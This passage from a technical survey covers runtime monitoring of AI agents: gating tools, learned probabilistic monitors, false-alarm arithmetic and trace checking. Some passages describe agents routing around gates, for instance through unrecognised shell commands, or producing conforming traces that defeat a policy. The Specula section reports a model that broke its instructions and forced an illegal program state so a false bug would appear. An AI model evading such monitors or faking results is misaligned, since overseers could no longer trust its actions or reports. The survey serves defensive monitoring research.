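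With Agent-C, all five models followed the formal rules in every run on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. The table shows three of the five.

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, no gate | Completed within the rules, no gate | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
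| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

In another 17 retail tasks, users tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of them without a gate and in none with Agent-C.

The theorem predicts the perfect conformance, which is little evidence that the rules capture the written policy. The last two columns count a task only if the agent also kept the rules, so they don't show that blocking helps agents complete more tasks. Without the gate, Claude completed 76.5% of retail tasks within the rules and broke a rule in another 7.0%. If it also finished all of those, it completed 83.5% in total, more than the 80.5% with Agent-C. The same uncertainty affects every row, so blocking may have reduced the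 number of tasks completed.

How the gate handles a refusal also affects the outcome. With backtracking, the smaller Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks within the rules, compared with 36.5% when it was prompted again. The checks and retries also take time. Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without it.

### When an alarm changes the run

Under a monitor that only logs, run B continues to L R V N. If a gate refuses the early refund, the agent may then verify the customer and pay properly:

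| | After the lookup | The agent proposes R | The rest of the run | Final trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | L | L R, alarm | V N | L R V N |
| Blocking | L | L, refund refused | V R N | L V R N |

The final trace under blocking conforms, so a later audit of executed calls would find nothing wrong. To know how often its agent attempts improper refunds, the shop has to record refused calls separately, as C-Trace does. If the refused R were kept in the trace, the later, proper refund would look like a second payment.

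A refusal also affects the rest of the run. The agent may correct itself, give up, or look for another route to the same result, perhaps a shell command that the abstraction function doesn't recognise. According to Anand and colleagues, an agent that gets no guidance may keep trying calls that the gate blocks. A compliance rate from logged runs is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen once the same rules start blocking calls.

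False alarms do more harm when a monitor blocks actions than when it only logs them. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds, of which ten are improper. The monitor catches nine of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, about 100 refunds. If it only logs, someone has to review 109 alarms, which takes about nine hours at five minutes each. If it blocks, it denies about 100 customers money they are owed. Blocking is worthwhile only if preventing one improper refund matters more than wrongly refusing eleven proper ones. The same comparison applies to alarms based on an estimated probability of a future violation, with the added difficulty that the agent has not yet done anything wrong.

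A false alarm can cause a real violation. If the gate wrongly blocks the notice after a refund, it turns a good run into run C. *AgentLTL* warns that stopping partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, if an agent cancels an order and then can't pay the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money.

A false alarm is also harder to discover after a refusal. When an alarm on D's search is only logged, the reviewer can see that the agent went on to pay and notify the customer as usual, but a refusal prevents those steps.

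The shop can reduce these drawbacks by matching the response to the action. Refunds are hard to reverse, and the main rules about them have bad prefixes, so it makes sense to gate them. A search does no damage, so an unexpected one needs at most a log entry. When a notice is missing, the most useful response is to remind the agent while it can still send it.

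## Reference models with probabilities

Every reference so far divides traces into those it allows and those it does not. This is little help with a run that has broken no rule but is going badly. Suppose the refund agent has tried and failed three times to verify a customer. The customer may yet find the right code, so the verdict is still "not yet decided", as it was when the run began. But if most runs with three failed attempts end without a refund, the shop would like to know while a person can still take over.

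Yes-or-no policies also work poorly with uncertain observations. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.45 that one message refers to a confidential company and 0.25 that another does. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 records "no" for both. Yet the probability that at least one of the messages refers to the company is at least 0.45 and could be as high as 0.70.

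The probabilities in a reference model can measure how likely a run is to fail, how unusual it is, or how likely it is to have broken a rule. These measures are easy to confuse, but only the last one measures conformance to a policy.

### The refund agent as a Markov decision process

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, argues that the useful question about an agent is no longer whether it will fail but how probable failure is within a given time or budget. The paper answers it with a Markov decision process, a model that separates what the agent chooses from what happens next. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and for each state s and action a the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. (Koohestani's definition also includes rewards and a discount factor, which a calculation of failure probability doesn't need.)

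For the shop, four states are enough: Unverified, Verified, Done and Failed. A run ends in Done if the customer gets her money and in Failed if she doesn't. The actions are tool calls. These made-up counts come from 100 runs:

| State | Tool call | Calls | What followed | Estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Verify | 100 | 90 Verified, 10 Failed | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| Verified | Refund to card | 60 | 57 Done, 3 Failed | 0.95 and 0.05 |
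| Verified | Pay in store credit | 30 | 24 Done, 6 Failed | 0.80 and 0.20 |

If the agent always refunds to the card, a run fails either at verification or at the payment:

$$P(\text{failure}) = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.145$$

If the agent always pays in store credit, the probability of failure is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28. In the log, 19 of the 100 runs failed. This rate of 0.19 lies between the failure probabilities for the two tools because the agent used both.

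The calculation assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the tool call. If customers who needed three attempts at verification also have more trouble with payments, the state Verified combines runs with different outcome probabilities, and 0.05 is wrong for both groups.

### AgentGuard: learning the model during operation

Nobody has such a model of an agent in advance, so AgentGuard builds one as the agent works. It records each tool call as a move from one state to another, updates the counts, and periodically passes the model to Storm, a program that computes probabilities of this kind. If a result crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

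Koohestani illustrates AgentGuard with RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. Its states include "Understand the bug", "Collect information" and "Try to fix the bug". AgentGuard can compute the highest probability of reaching a fix, or the smallest expected number of cycles before the agent finishes. A very high number of cycles suggests that the agent is repeating steps without making progress, and the operator can stop it before it exhausts its budget.

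The paper presents a proof of concept and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Storm's answer is exact for the learned model, but that model is estimated from past runs, and Koohestani accepts that runtime verification can prove nothing about paths nobody has observed. The counts also go out of date when the developers change the prompt or switch language models. A developer still has to define the states by hand.

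### TriCEGAR: learning the states as well

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made states with a decision tree. At each tool call, the system saves a snapshot of selected variables, such as whether a test has passed or how many files the agent has written. The tree sorts snapshots by yes-or-no conditions on these variables, called predicates, and each leaf is one state of the model. Developers no longer define the states, but they still choose which variables to save.

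The tree picks the predicate that best predicts the agent's next tool call. Let B be a group of snapshots and H the entropy of the next call, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A predicate π splits B into $B_{\text{true}}$ and $B_{\text{false}}$, and its information gain is the uncertainty that the split removes:

$$IG(B,\pi) = H(B) - \frac{|B_{\text{true}}|}{|B|}\,H(B_{\text{true}}) - \frac{|B_{\text{false}}|}{|B|}\,H(B_{\text{false}})$$

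For example, in four of eight snapshots of the refund agent, the customer is verified and the next call is a refund. In the other four, she is unverified and the next call is a verification. The uncertainty about the next call is 1 bit. Splitting on "customer verified" removes all of it, so the gain is 1 bit. Splitting on "amount above €50" gains nothing if each half still contains two refunds and two verifications. The tree therefore splits on "customer verified", and it stops growing when no predicate gains more than a set minimum.

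Predicting the next call is convenient because the log already records it, but it can merge states that a conformance monitor needs to distinguish. After a refund, the agent's next call is a notification whether the money went to the right account (run F) or the wrong one (run G). Splitting on the payee doesn't improve the prediction, so the tree merges the two runs, and no monitor that sees only the merged states can judge both correctly. The paper's appendix mentions splitting by whether the run later violates a property instead, but this requires labels that a raw log doesn't have.

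TriCEGAR then builds a Markov decision process on the leaves and uses Storm to compute bounds on the probabilities of failure and success. These bounds hold however the agent chooses its tools. For the shop, the probability of failure lies between 0.145 and 0.28, and the probability of success between 0.72 and 0.855.

The prototype computes only the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. Both are optimistic because they assume an agent that always makes the best choice, although Koohestani and colleagues describe such bounds as conservative indicators of risk. A warning based on the lowest probability of failure comes only when even the best choices would probably fail. It can also come too late because stalling lowers that probability. If the agent can search the help pages forever, the lowest probability of failure for the shop drops from 0.145 to 0.10, because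 an agent that never attempts the payment can't fail at it. Using the highest probability of failure would give a more cautious warning.

The bounds also leave out sampling error. Six failures in 30 payments of store credit are compatible with a true failure rate between about 8% and 39%.

### Run likelihood and its false alarms

TriCEGAR's other signal is how well a run fits past behaviour. The likelihood of a run ρ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

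$$\Pr(\rho) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} P(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1})$$

Verifying a customer and refunding her card has a likelihood of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Verifying her and then failing to pay her in store credit has a likelihood of 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The monitor flags runs whose likelihoods are unusually low compared with those of earlier runs.

Each factor is the probability of the outcome given the tool the agent chose, so it doesn't reflect how likely the agent was to choose that tool. If the agent suddenly paid every customer in store credit, the successful payments would look almost as ordinary as card refunds.

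Koohestani and colleagues tested the method on an agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 baseline traces from randomised file operations and another 1,000 with injected anomalies, such as extremely long or short runs, unbalanced read-write ratios, and malformed file paths. The monitor detected abnormal run lengths and read-write ratios, but raised many false alarms about the ratios. The paper gives no rates and no separate result for malformed paths.

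Koohestani and colleagues attribute the false alarms to states that group different behaviours together. Their design includes a refinement loop that uses counterexamples to find which states to split further, but they had not yet implemented it, so the test could not show whether it would remove the false alarms. The baseline runs also varied in their ratio of reads to writes, which may have made the anomalies hard to distinguish from normal runs however the states were defined.

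The method has two other built-in sources of false alarms. First, it assigns probability zero to any transition absent from the log. If a card refund times out for the first time and the agent handles it properly, the factor for that step is still zero, so the likelihood of the whole run is zero, however ordinary the other steps were.

Smoothing is the usual way to give unseen outcomes a small probability instead of zero. Koohestani and colleagues deliberately leave it out so that the model reflects only observed behaviour. The model can therefore understate the risk of failure. If none of the first 20 card refunds fails, it treats failure at that step as impossible.

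The other source of low likelihood is length, because every extra step multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than 1. If each step has probability 0.9, a 10-step run has a likelihood of 0.35 and a 50-step run has a likelihood of 0.005, even though the steps in both are equally ordinary. A fixed threshold of 0.01 would flag every such 50-step run.

TriCEGAR's answer during a run is to compare like with like. At set checkpoints, for example after 10, 20 and 30 steps, it takes the logarithm of the likelihood so far, $\ell_k$, and compares it with the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of earlier runs at the same step. It warns if

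$$\ell_k < \mu_k - z\,\sigma_k,$$

where z sets the strictness. This removes most of the length effect, but each checkpoint gives a good run another chance to trigger an alarm. At 5% each, five checkpoints could together flag up to 25% of good runs. The simpler rule for finished runs has no such correction and compares runs of all lengths with one average.

The effect of length on likelihood also hides omitted steps. Run C (L V R) lacks the notification, so its likelihood has one fewer factor and can never be lower than that of the same run with the notification. A rule that flags only low likelihoods will miss this omission unless the model includes stopping as a step with its own probability.

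### PrefixGuard: warnings learned from outcomes

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to predict failure directly, using finished runs marked only as successes or failures. A small network assigns each step to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of these events, then produces a risk score after every step. The monitor learns to give high scores to failed runs with at most three steps left if the warning horizon is three steps, or to every prefix of a failed run if the horizon is unlimited.

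Huang and colleagues take the highest score from each successful run in a separate calibration set, then set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of those runs would have triggered an alarm. The table shows the results on new runs from four benchmarks, averaged over three trainings. In the last column, a missed failure counts as zero.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs with an alarm | Average share of a failed run left at the alarm |
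|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| τ²-bench | Unlimited | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (tasks with skills) | 3 steps | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
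| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

On τ²-bench, a short horizon detects nearly every failure, but usually near the end of the run. An unlimited horizon misses more failures but leaves over half the run to intervene. WebArena runs average nine steps, so 3.5% of a run is less than one step.

Calibration guarantees that the chance of an alarm on a future successful run is at most 10%, provided that calibration runs and future runs are exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. This limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can exceed it. On τ²-bench, all 18 trained monitors had alarm rates above 10% on successful runs, but they shared the same calibration and test runs, and chance differences between two sets of 718 successful runs can easily move the rate by a percentage point or two.

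The assumption is more likely to fail in a shop than in a benchmark, because a new language model, a sales campaign or a gate that changes how runs unfold would break it. Every task in the test runs also appeared in the training runs, and Huang and colleagues have not measured performance on new tasks or agents.

Even if the rates hold, false alarms could outnumber correct ones. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 refund conversations were heading for failure, a monitor with the short-horizon rates for τ²-bench would raise 20 correct alarms and about 120 false ones.

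People can't interpret the recurrent network's inner state, so Huang and colleagues also derive a finite automaton from the same events. They start with a tree of all the event sequences in the training runs and merge branches whose failure rates are statistically compatible. The automata averaged between 5 and 32 states, depending on the benchmark and horizon. Their AUPRC, which measures how well a monitor ranks prefixes near failure above the rest, was about 91% of the network's.

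The automaton shows where a run went wrong. In one customer-service run, the agent first entered a state with a failure risk of 0.965 at step 13, tried further repairs, and returned to that state at step 19 without ever having changed the phone's network mode.

Unlike TriCEGAR, PrefixGuard smooths its counts, so an automaton state that no calibration run visited gets the average risk instead of zero. But the 10% guarantee covers only the network. The automaton's risks and threshold come from the same calibration runs, so the argument behind the guarantee doesn't apply to the automaton.

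### Usual and permitted

These learned references describe what agents usually do or which runs usually fail, whereas a policy describes what agents may do. Suppose the shop's log also contains 40 runs in which the agent paid without verifying the customer, and every payment went through. In the Markov model, that step leads from Unverified to Done with probability 1. The forbidden run then has a likelihood of 1, higher than the 0.855 of a proper card refund. The lowest achievable probability of failure falls to zero, and an agent achieves it by always skipping verification.

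| Run | Common in the log? | Permitted? | Reference learned from the log | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify, then refund | Yes | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Refund without verification, a habit of the agent | Yes | No | Missed violation | Alarm |
| Proper refund through a tool added yesterday | No | Yes | False alarm | Passes |
| Two refunds for one order, never seen before | No | No | Alarm | Alarm |

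Training only on successful runs doesn't solve the problem, since run B would count as a success. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail runs from τ²-bench against five rules, including one on where refunds may go. Of the 265 successful runs, 21 (7.9%) broke at least one rule, and a monitor that learns from outcomes would count all 21 as examples of good behaviour. In five of them, the tools never rejected the offending call.

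A learned reference can work alongside written rules, though. Huang and colleagues ran their automaton in parallel with one for the rule that an agent must read something between any two changes it makes. A single state of the learned automaton, with an estimated failure risk of 0.138, then split into three:

| Status of the rule | Visits | Risk of failure within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has read something since its last change | 283 | 0.098 |
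| A read is still due | 53 | 0.158 |
| The agent has broken the rule | 69 | 0.308 |

The written rule improved the automaton's risk estimate, raising its AUPRC from 0.457 to 0.510. But even after a violation, the estimated risk of imminent failure was only about 31%, so a shop that wants to know about violations has to report the status of the rule itself.

A learned automaton can join pieces of different runs into a path that no agent took, so Huang and colleagues confirmed each flagged violation in the original trace before counting it.

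### Bounds on the risk of a violation

Solko-Breslin and colleagues leave the human-written policy unchanged and attach probabilities only to the facts it depends on. Their gate computes an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action violates the policy and blocks the action if that limit is too high.

In the paper's example, an agent redacts file A, joins it to file B and prepares to e-mail the result to an outside vendor. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The message would leak sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and redaction fails.

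| Assumption | A is sensitive and redaction fails | The message leaks data |
|---|---|---|
| All three facts are independent | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 |
| Any relationship is possible, worst case | The smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files, and leaks from A and B never coincide. A rule that blocks at 30% would stop the e-mail under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the one that assumes independence.

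The gap can be much larger. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, and the attempts are assumed independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But such tools tend to repeat their mistakes, so the true chance may still be 0.1.

Calculating the exact worst case requires considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead solve a simpler problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case, so the simplification never allows an action whose risk exceeds the threshold, though it may block some actions unnecessarily.

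The theorem assumes that the detector's error rates are correct, but these are usually estimated from tests. If a detector makes no mistakes in 100 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still about 3%, so the gate should use 3%. The theorem also assumes that the rules for how each tool passes on sensitive data are correct, which is hard to ensure for scripts that the agent writes itself. Finally, it assumes that attackers can't change the error rates, which is a strong assumption for a detector that reads customers' messages.

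In tests on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, the gate blocked every action that the exact calculation would have blocked, at thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. Almost all of its blocks were correct, and a check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. A method that assumed independence caught only 60% of the unsafe actions in one benchmark at the 20% threshold. These results show that the approximation is close, not that the gate prevents real leaks, because the researchers generated the error rates at random and used the exact calculation as the correct answer. They also left out the more complex runs, for which that calculation was infeasible.

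Long runs are a weakness here too. Suppose the agent merges 20 files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive. The worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 20 × 5% = 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. The gate would block every attempt to send the result, even if all 20 files were harmless. Knowing how the facts are related can lower this bound, but somebody has to supply that information.

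### Policies that score the whole path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose that every policy should return a probability. Policy j is a function of the agent A, the path so far $P_i$, the proposed action s\* and a record Σ of what the organisation's other agents have done:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0,1]$$

The function returns the probability that the proposed action violates policy j. An ordinary rule is a special case that returns only 0 or 1. For example, "No refund before verification" returns 1 if s\* is a refund and the path contains no verification, and 0 otherwise. The function must give the same score for the same inputs so that an auditor can reproduce each decision.

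A central engine combines the scores into the probability that the action violates at least one policy:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

It then lets the action proceed, pauses it for a hint or a person's approval, or blocks it. The organisation sets a risk budget, which limits the expected number of violations across all its agents, and tries to complete as much useful work as possible within that limit.

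The formula for combining scores assumes independence. If two policies return 0.3 and 0.2, it gives 0.44, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. Low scores also accumulate, so ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, which might block an action that every policy rates as low risk. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that organisations first run new policies without blocking.

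The proposal is conceptual and reports no experiments. It can prevent violations only if every action passes through the engine. A risk budget reflects the actual risk only if the scores are true probabilities, meaning that about 70% of actions that score 0.7 are violations.

No system has shown this yet, including the paper's own example, a product of Kyvvu, the company where two of the paper's three authors work. Kyvvu's scores indicate how serious a concern is, not how likely a violation is. For instance, one suggested policy scores an external message by dividing the sensitivity of the data the agent has accessed by the highest possible level. Data at half the maximum level gives 0.5, whether or not the message contains any of it. To turn such scores into probabilities, an organisation would need many runs that people have labelled as violating or compliant. Kaptein and colleagues write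 that such labelled runs do not yet exist on the necessary scale.

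## Deciding whether the agent, the reference or the record is at fault

An organisation can't label its agent's runs as violating or compliant simply by copying the monitor's verdicts. Suppose the refund shop's monitor raises an alarm on the trace L R V N because the payment came before the verification. The agent may have paid too early. But if the verification service's clock runs fast, the agent may have followed the procedure, and rewriting its instructions would waste the shop's time. *OmniLink* (2026), a tool for checking the traces of concurrent programs, does not assume that the program, its logging statements or the model is correct. The shop has just as much reason to doubt its agent, its record and its reference policy.

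### From an alarm to its cause

A refund alarm can have five causes:

| Cause | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke the policy | It paid before verifying the customer | The payment and verification services' own records show the same order |
| The reference policy is wrong or too coarse | It allows one refund call, and the agent retried after a failed payment | The shop accepts what the agent did |
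| The conformance relation is too strict | The monitor requires an exact match with L V R N, and the agent produced V L R N | The policy leaves the order of L and V free |
| The mapping to events is faulty | A call that only calculates the refund amount appears as R | The tool's documentation shows that the call moves no money |
| The record is faulty | V's timestamp is two minutes late | The verification service's clock disagrees with the others |

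Checking the record first makes sense because every other judgement depends on it. The shop can then check the mapping by comparing each event with the full details of the step. If both are right, it can check whether the policy's text permits the trace. If it does, the relation is too strict. If the text forbids the trace, somebody with authority over refunds has to decide whether the text reflects what the shop wants. If it does, the violation is real. The shop shouldn't stop at the first fault it finds, since a run can have both a bad timestamp and an improper refund.

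This is possible only if the alarm leads back to the full record. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (Silaş and Crăciun, 2026) describes a monitor for Kubernetes, software that runs applications on a group of machines that several teams may share. Each alert contains little more than an event type and the identifier of an entry in the audit log. In one staged test, a user from team A listed team B's programs. The log entry showed that the request had succeeded and which permission had allowed it. An administrator had granted that permission to the wrong team.

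The event that triggers an alarm may come well after the mistake. If the shop's system prompt tells the agent to refund regular customers immediately, the monitor will flag the refund, but the shop has to correct the prompt.

### Violations that raised no alarm

A missed violation gives the shop nothing to investigate until a customer complains or the accounts don't balance. The possible explanations mirror those for an alarm:

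| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| There was no violation | The customer says that no refund came, but the agent paid and her bank is slow |
| The reference policy is too weak | No rule stops the agent from changing a customer's email address before the refund |
| The conformance relation is too loose | The monitor accepts L, V, R and N in any order, so L R V N passes |
| The mapping to events is faulty | R leaves out the payee, so a refund to the wrong account looks normal |
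| The record is faulty | A script paid the refund directly, and the log contains no R |

An agent or an attacker can also defeat the purpose of a policy with a trace that fits it perfectly.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 16% of good runs and misses 5% of violating ones. Both figures lie within the ranges that Kahani and colleagues measured for C-Trace with 10% label noise. If one run in 1,000 is a violation, 100,000 runs divide as follows:

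| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good runs | 15,984 | 83,916 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 16,079 | 83,921 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.16} \approx 0.6\%.$$

That is about one in 169. At five minutes per alarm, the shop would spend 1,340 hours to find 95 violations. Catching the last five would hardly change the share, which would rise only from 0.59% to 0.62%. Reducing false alarms has far more effect:

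| False alarms on good runs | Alarms in 100,000 runs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16,079 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1,094 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 195 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 105 | 90% |

These expected numbers are correct only if the two error rates hold for the shop's own customers. That is doubtful if the rates come from test conversations written to provoke errors. The runs don't have to be independent of one another.

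The shop could add a second monitor with the same error rates and investigate only when both raise an alarm. If the monitors' errors are independent among good runs and among violating runs, the share of alarms that are real rises to 3.4%, but the share of violations missed also rises, to almost 10%. If both monitors read the same faulty label and always make the same mistakes, adding the second one changes neither share.

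Long runs add to the problem when a monitor judges every event separately. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per event, the probability that a good run of 500 events raises at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

This assumes that every event has the same false-alarm rate and that false alarms are independent of each other. Without independence, the probability of a false alarm in a run could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the false alarms all fall in the same few runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one. The average is half a false alarm per run in every case. With independence, keeping the probability at 1% per run would require a rate of no more than about one false alarm in 50,000 events.

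False alarms probably cluster, because one bad rule produces the same alarm repeatedly. If 9,000 of the 16,000 alarms come from a single mistake in the mapping, the shop can remove them all with one correction. It still has to check that the 9,000 don't include a real violation that looks the same.

At these rates, reviewing random runs is a poor way to find missed violations. Only about one in 17,000 runs without an alarm is a violation, so a review of 1,000 such runs would find none 94% of the time. The shop can learn more by feeding the monitor traces known to be bad, such as L R V N, and counting how many pass. This measures the miss rate only for the kinds of violation somebody thought to include.

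### Splitting a state or loosening the comparison

Once the shop knows that an alarm was false, it has to change something without hiding real violations. Model checking has a systematic method for this, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A model checker often works on a simplified model in which one abstract state stands for many detailed states. When it finds a path to an error, it checks whether the real system can follow the same path. If so, the error is real. Otherwise, the path is spurious, and some abstract state along it must combine detailed states that behave differently. The method splits that state and repeats the search.

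A monitor can use the same steps, but its path comes from an actual run, so the violation, rather than the path, may be spurious. For an AI agent, the replay has to use the stored record, because running the agent again may produce a different sequence of calls.

A retry after a failed payment appears in the trace as L V R R N. The shop's automaton moves from "Ready" to "Paid" at the first R and treats the second as an error. The full record shows that the first call returned an error and no money moved, so "Paid" covers both successful and failed payments. The shop splits the state according to the result of the call and allows another attempt only if the payment failed.

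Alternatively, the shop could loosen the rule and allow two refund calls per order:

| Version of the rule | Failed payment, then a successful retry | Two successful payments |
|---|---|---|
| One refund call | False alarm | Caught |
| Up to two refund calls | Passes | Missed |
| One successful refund | Passes | Caught |

Both changes remove the false alarm, but the looser rule also lets the agent pay twice. Replacing a policy P with a looser policy P′ also allows the traces in $T(P') \setminus T(P)$. This is safe only if every run that can produce one of those traces is acceptable. V L R N meets this condition because the shop accepts L and V in either order. L V R R N does not, because either a harmless retry or a double payment can produce it, so the shop needs to split the state.

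Loosening can take two forms. *Leveraging Runtime Verification for the Monitoring of Digital Twins* (Hallé, Soueidi and Falcone, 2023) considers virtual copies of physical systems that run alongside the originals. A copy and its original can differ harmlessly because sensors are imprecise, because nearly simultaneous events get recorded in different orders, or because the copy leaves out part of the original's state. A monitor can tolerate these differences by accepting anything sufficiently similar to a single prediction, or by allowing several predictions and requiring an exact match with one of them.

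The second form is safer for the shop. The first form would have to accept both the harmless V L R N and L R V N, where the agent pays too early, because both are the same edit distance from L V R N.

Splitting is only as reliable as the extra information it uses, in this case the payment service's report that the first payment failed. If the service reports an error after the money has gone out, the refined rule misses a double payment that the original rule would have caught. Splitting is also impossible if the log never recorded the result. The refinement loop planned for TriCEGAR would split states in this way, but it is untested.

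*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to ordinary software. AI coding agents write a formal model of a program, along with invariants, which are properties that must always hold. Specula compares the model with traces from the real program, searches the model for invariant violations and tries to reproduce each violation in the program. If a violation turns out to be spurious, the agents repair the model or the invariant.

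Across 48 systems, 47.5% of the violations that Specula tried to reproduce were real bugs. Another 48.8% were not, and the evidence from them went back into repairs. During the earlier comparison with traces, the mistakes that the agents corrected were distributed as follows:

| What was wrong | Share of corrected mistakes |
|---|---|
| The model of the program | 60.5% |
| The code that records the traces | 22.2% |
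| The invariants | 17.3% |

More than three-quarters of the mistakes were in the reference. The references were first drafts by language models, so a policy that people have used and corrected for a year should have fewer mistakes. The figures leave out bugs in the programs, so they don't show how often the program caused a mismatch.

The agents sometimes repaired a model so that it fit the traces but misrepresented the program. In one case, a server in a group that keeps identical logs received new entries from the group's leader. The real program deleted existing entries only if they conflicted with the new ones. An agent made the model fit the recorded trace by having it always overwrite existing entries. But the repaired model allowed a delayed message to erase an entry that the servers had already agreed on. Specula caught the mistake because it checks every repaired model against the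 invariants as well as the traces.

The shop can do the same by keeping a set of known violations and rejecting any repair that lets one of them pass. A repair that allows two refund calls would fail this test if the set includes a double payment.

Using a language model to investigate adds another source of error. When Cheng and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the weaker Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage. The model correctly rejected 33, but for the other six it violated its instructions and forced the running program into an illegal state to make the bug appear. A model that investigates refund alarms should therefore have to support its conclusions with records it can't alter.

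### Nine microprocessor units

A reference can also start out loose and become stricter as people learn more about the system. Chupilko and Kamkin describe how this happened with their toolkit for hardware. Its first version accepted only accurate models, which had to predict the exact order of events on each output port.

Users couldn't supply such models. Even nearly finished designs often had no written specification for individual units, and interviewing the engineers regularly took too much time. So the toolkit had to accept less precise references. A team could reuse part of an existing model of the whole processor, which usually ignored timing, or write an approximate model and refine it if necessary.

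The toolkit's users applied it to nine units of industrial microprocessors:

| Timing in the first model | Timing in the refined model | Units |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approximate | System interrupt controller |
| None | Accurate | Memory access unit |
| Approximate | Accurate | Translation lookaside buffer, north bridge data switch |
| None | No later model | Floating point unit |
| Approximate | No later model | Non-blocking L2 cache, table lookup unit |
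| Accurate | No later model | L2 cache bank controller, instruction buffer |

Seven of the nine units started with a model that was less than accurate, and four of those models later became more precise. Chupilko and Kamkin accept that simpler models probably make verification less thorough, but a team with a strict deadline may have no other choice. They don't report how many alarms each model raised or how many were false, so their experience shows that the approach is practical but not how much the imprecision affected verification.

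The shop could do the same by first checking only that V comes before R, then adding a deadline for notifications once it knows how long they normally take. But an agent may never stabilise as a chip design does, because a new language model or prompt can suddenly change its behaviour. Even the hardware teams had to revise the monitors for two units after engineers modified the designs.

### Checking program traces against TLA+ specifications

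TLA+ is a language for describing a system by its variables, their possible starting values and the steps that may change them. Engineers have traditionally used it to check designs. In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024), Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues use the same specifications to check what finished programs do. They add logging to a program and have a model checker search for a behaviour that the specification permits and that fits the log.

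The log may leave out some variables. Let S be the set of finite behaviours that the specification permits, and T the set of behaviours consistent with the log, with any values at all for whatever is missing. The trace passes if

$$S \cap T \neq \varnothing.$$

This definition makes incomplete logs risky. If the shop's log doesn't record the payee of a refund, the checker can fill in the correct account, so a refund to the wrong account passes. In the extreme case, a log that records only the number of steps fits any specification that permits a run of that length.

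Incomplete logs also make the search slower. For one 90-step trace with 16 participants, the checker examined 91 states with a complete log. When the log contained only event names, the checker examined about 557,000 states in its faster search mode and failed to finish within an hour in the other.

Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every program they tested, and traced them to three kinds of cause:

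- **An error in the program.** A coordinator should complete a transaction only when every participant is ready. If it counts "ready" messages without noting who sent them, a participant that repeats its message counts twice, and the coordinator may go ahead too early.
- **A specification that is too strict.** One program allowed a computer to send a message to itself. The specification ruled this out, and changing either of them would have resolved the mismatch.
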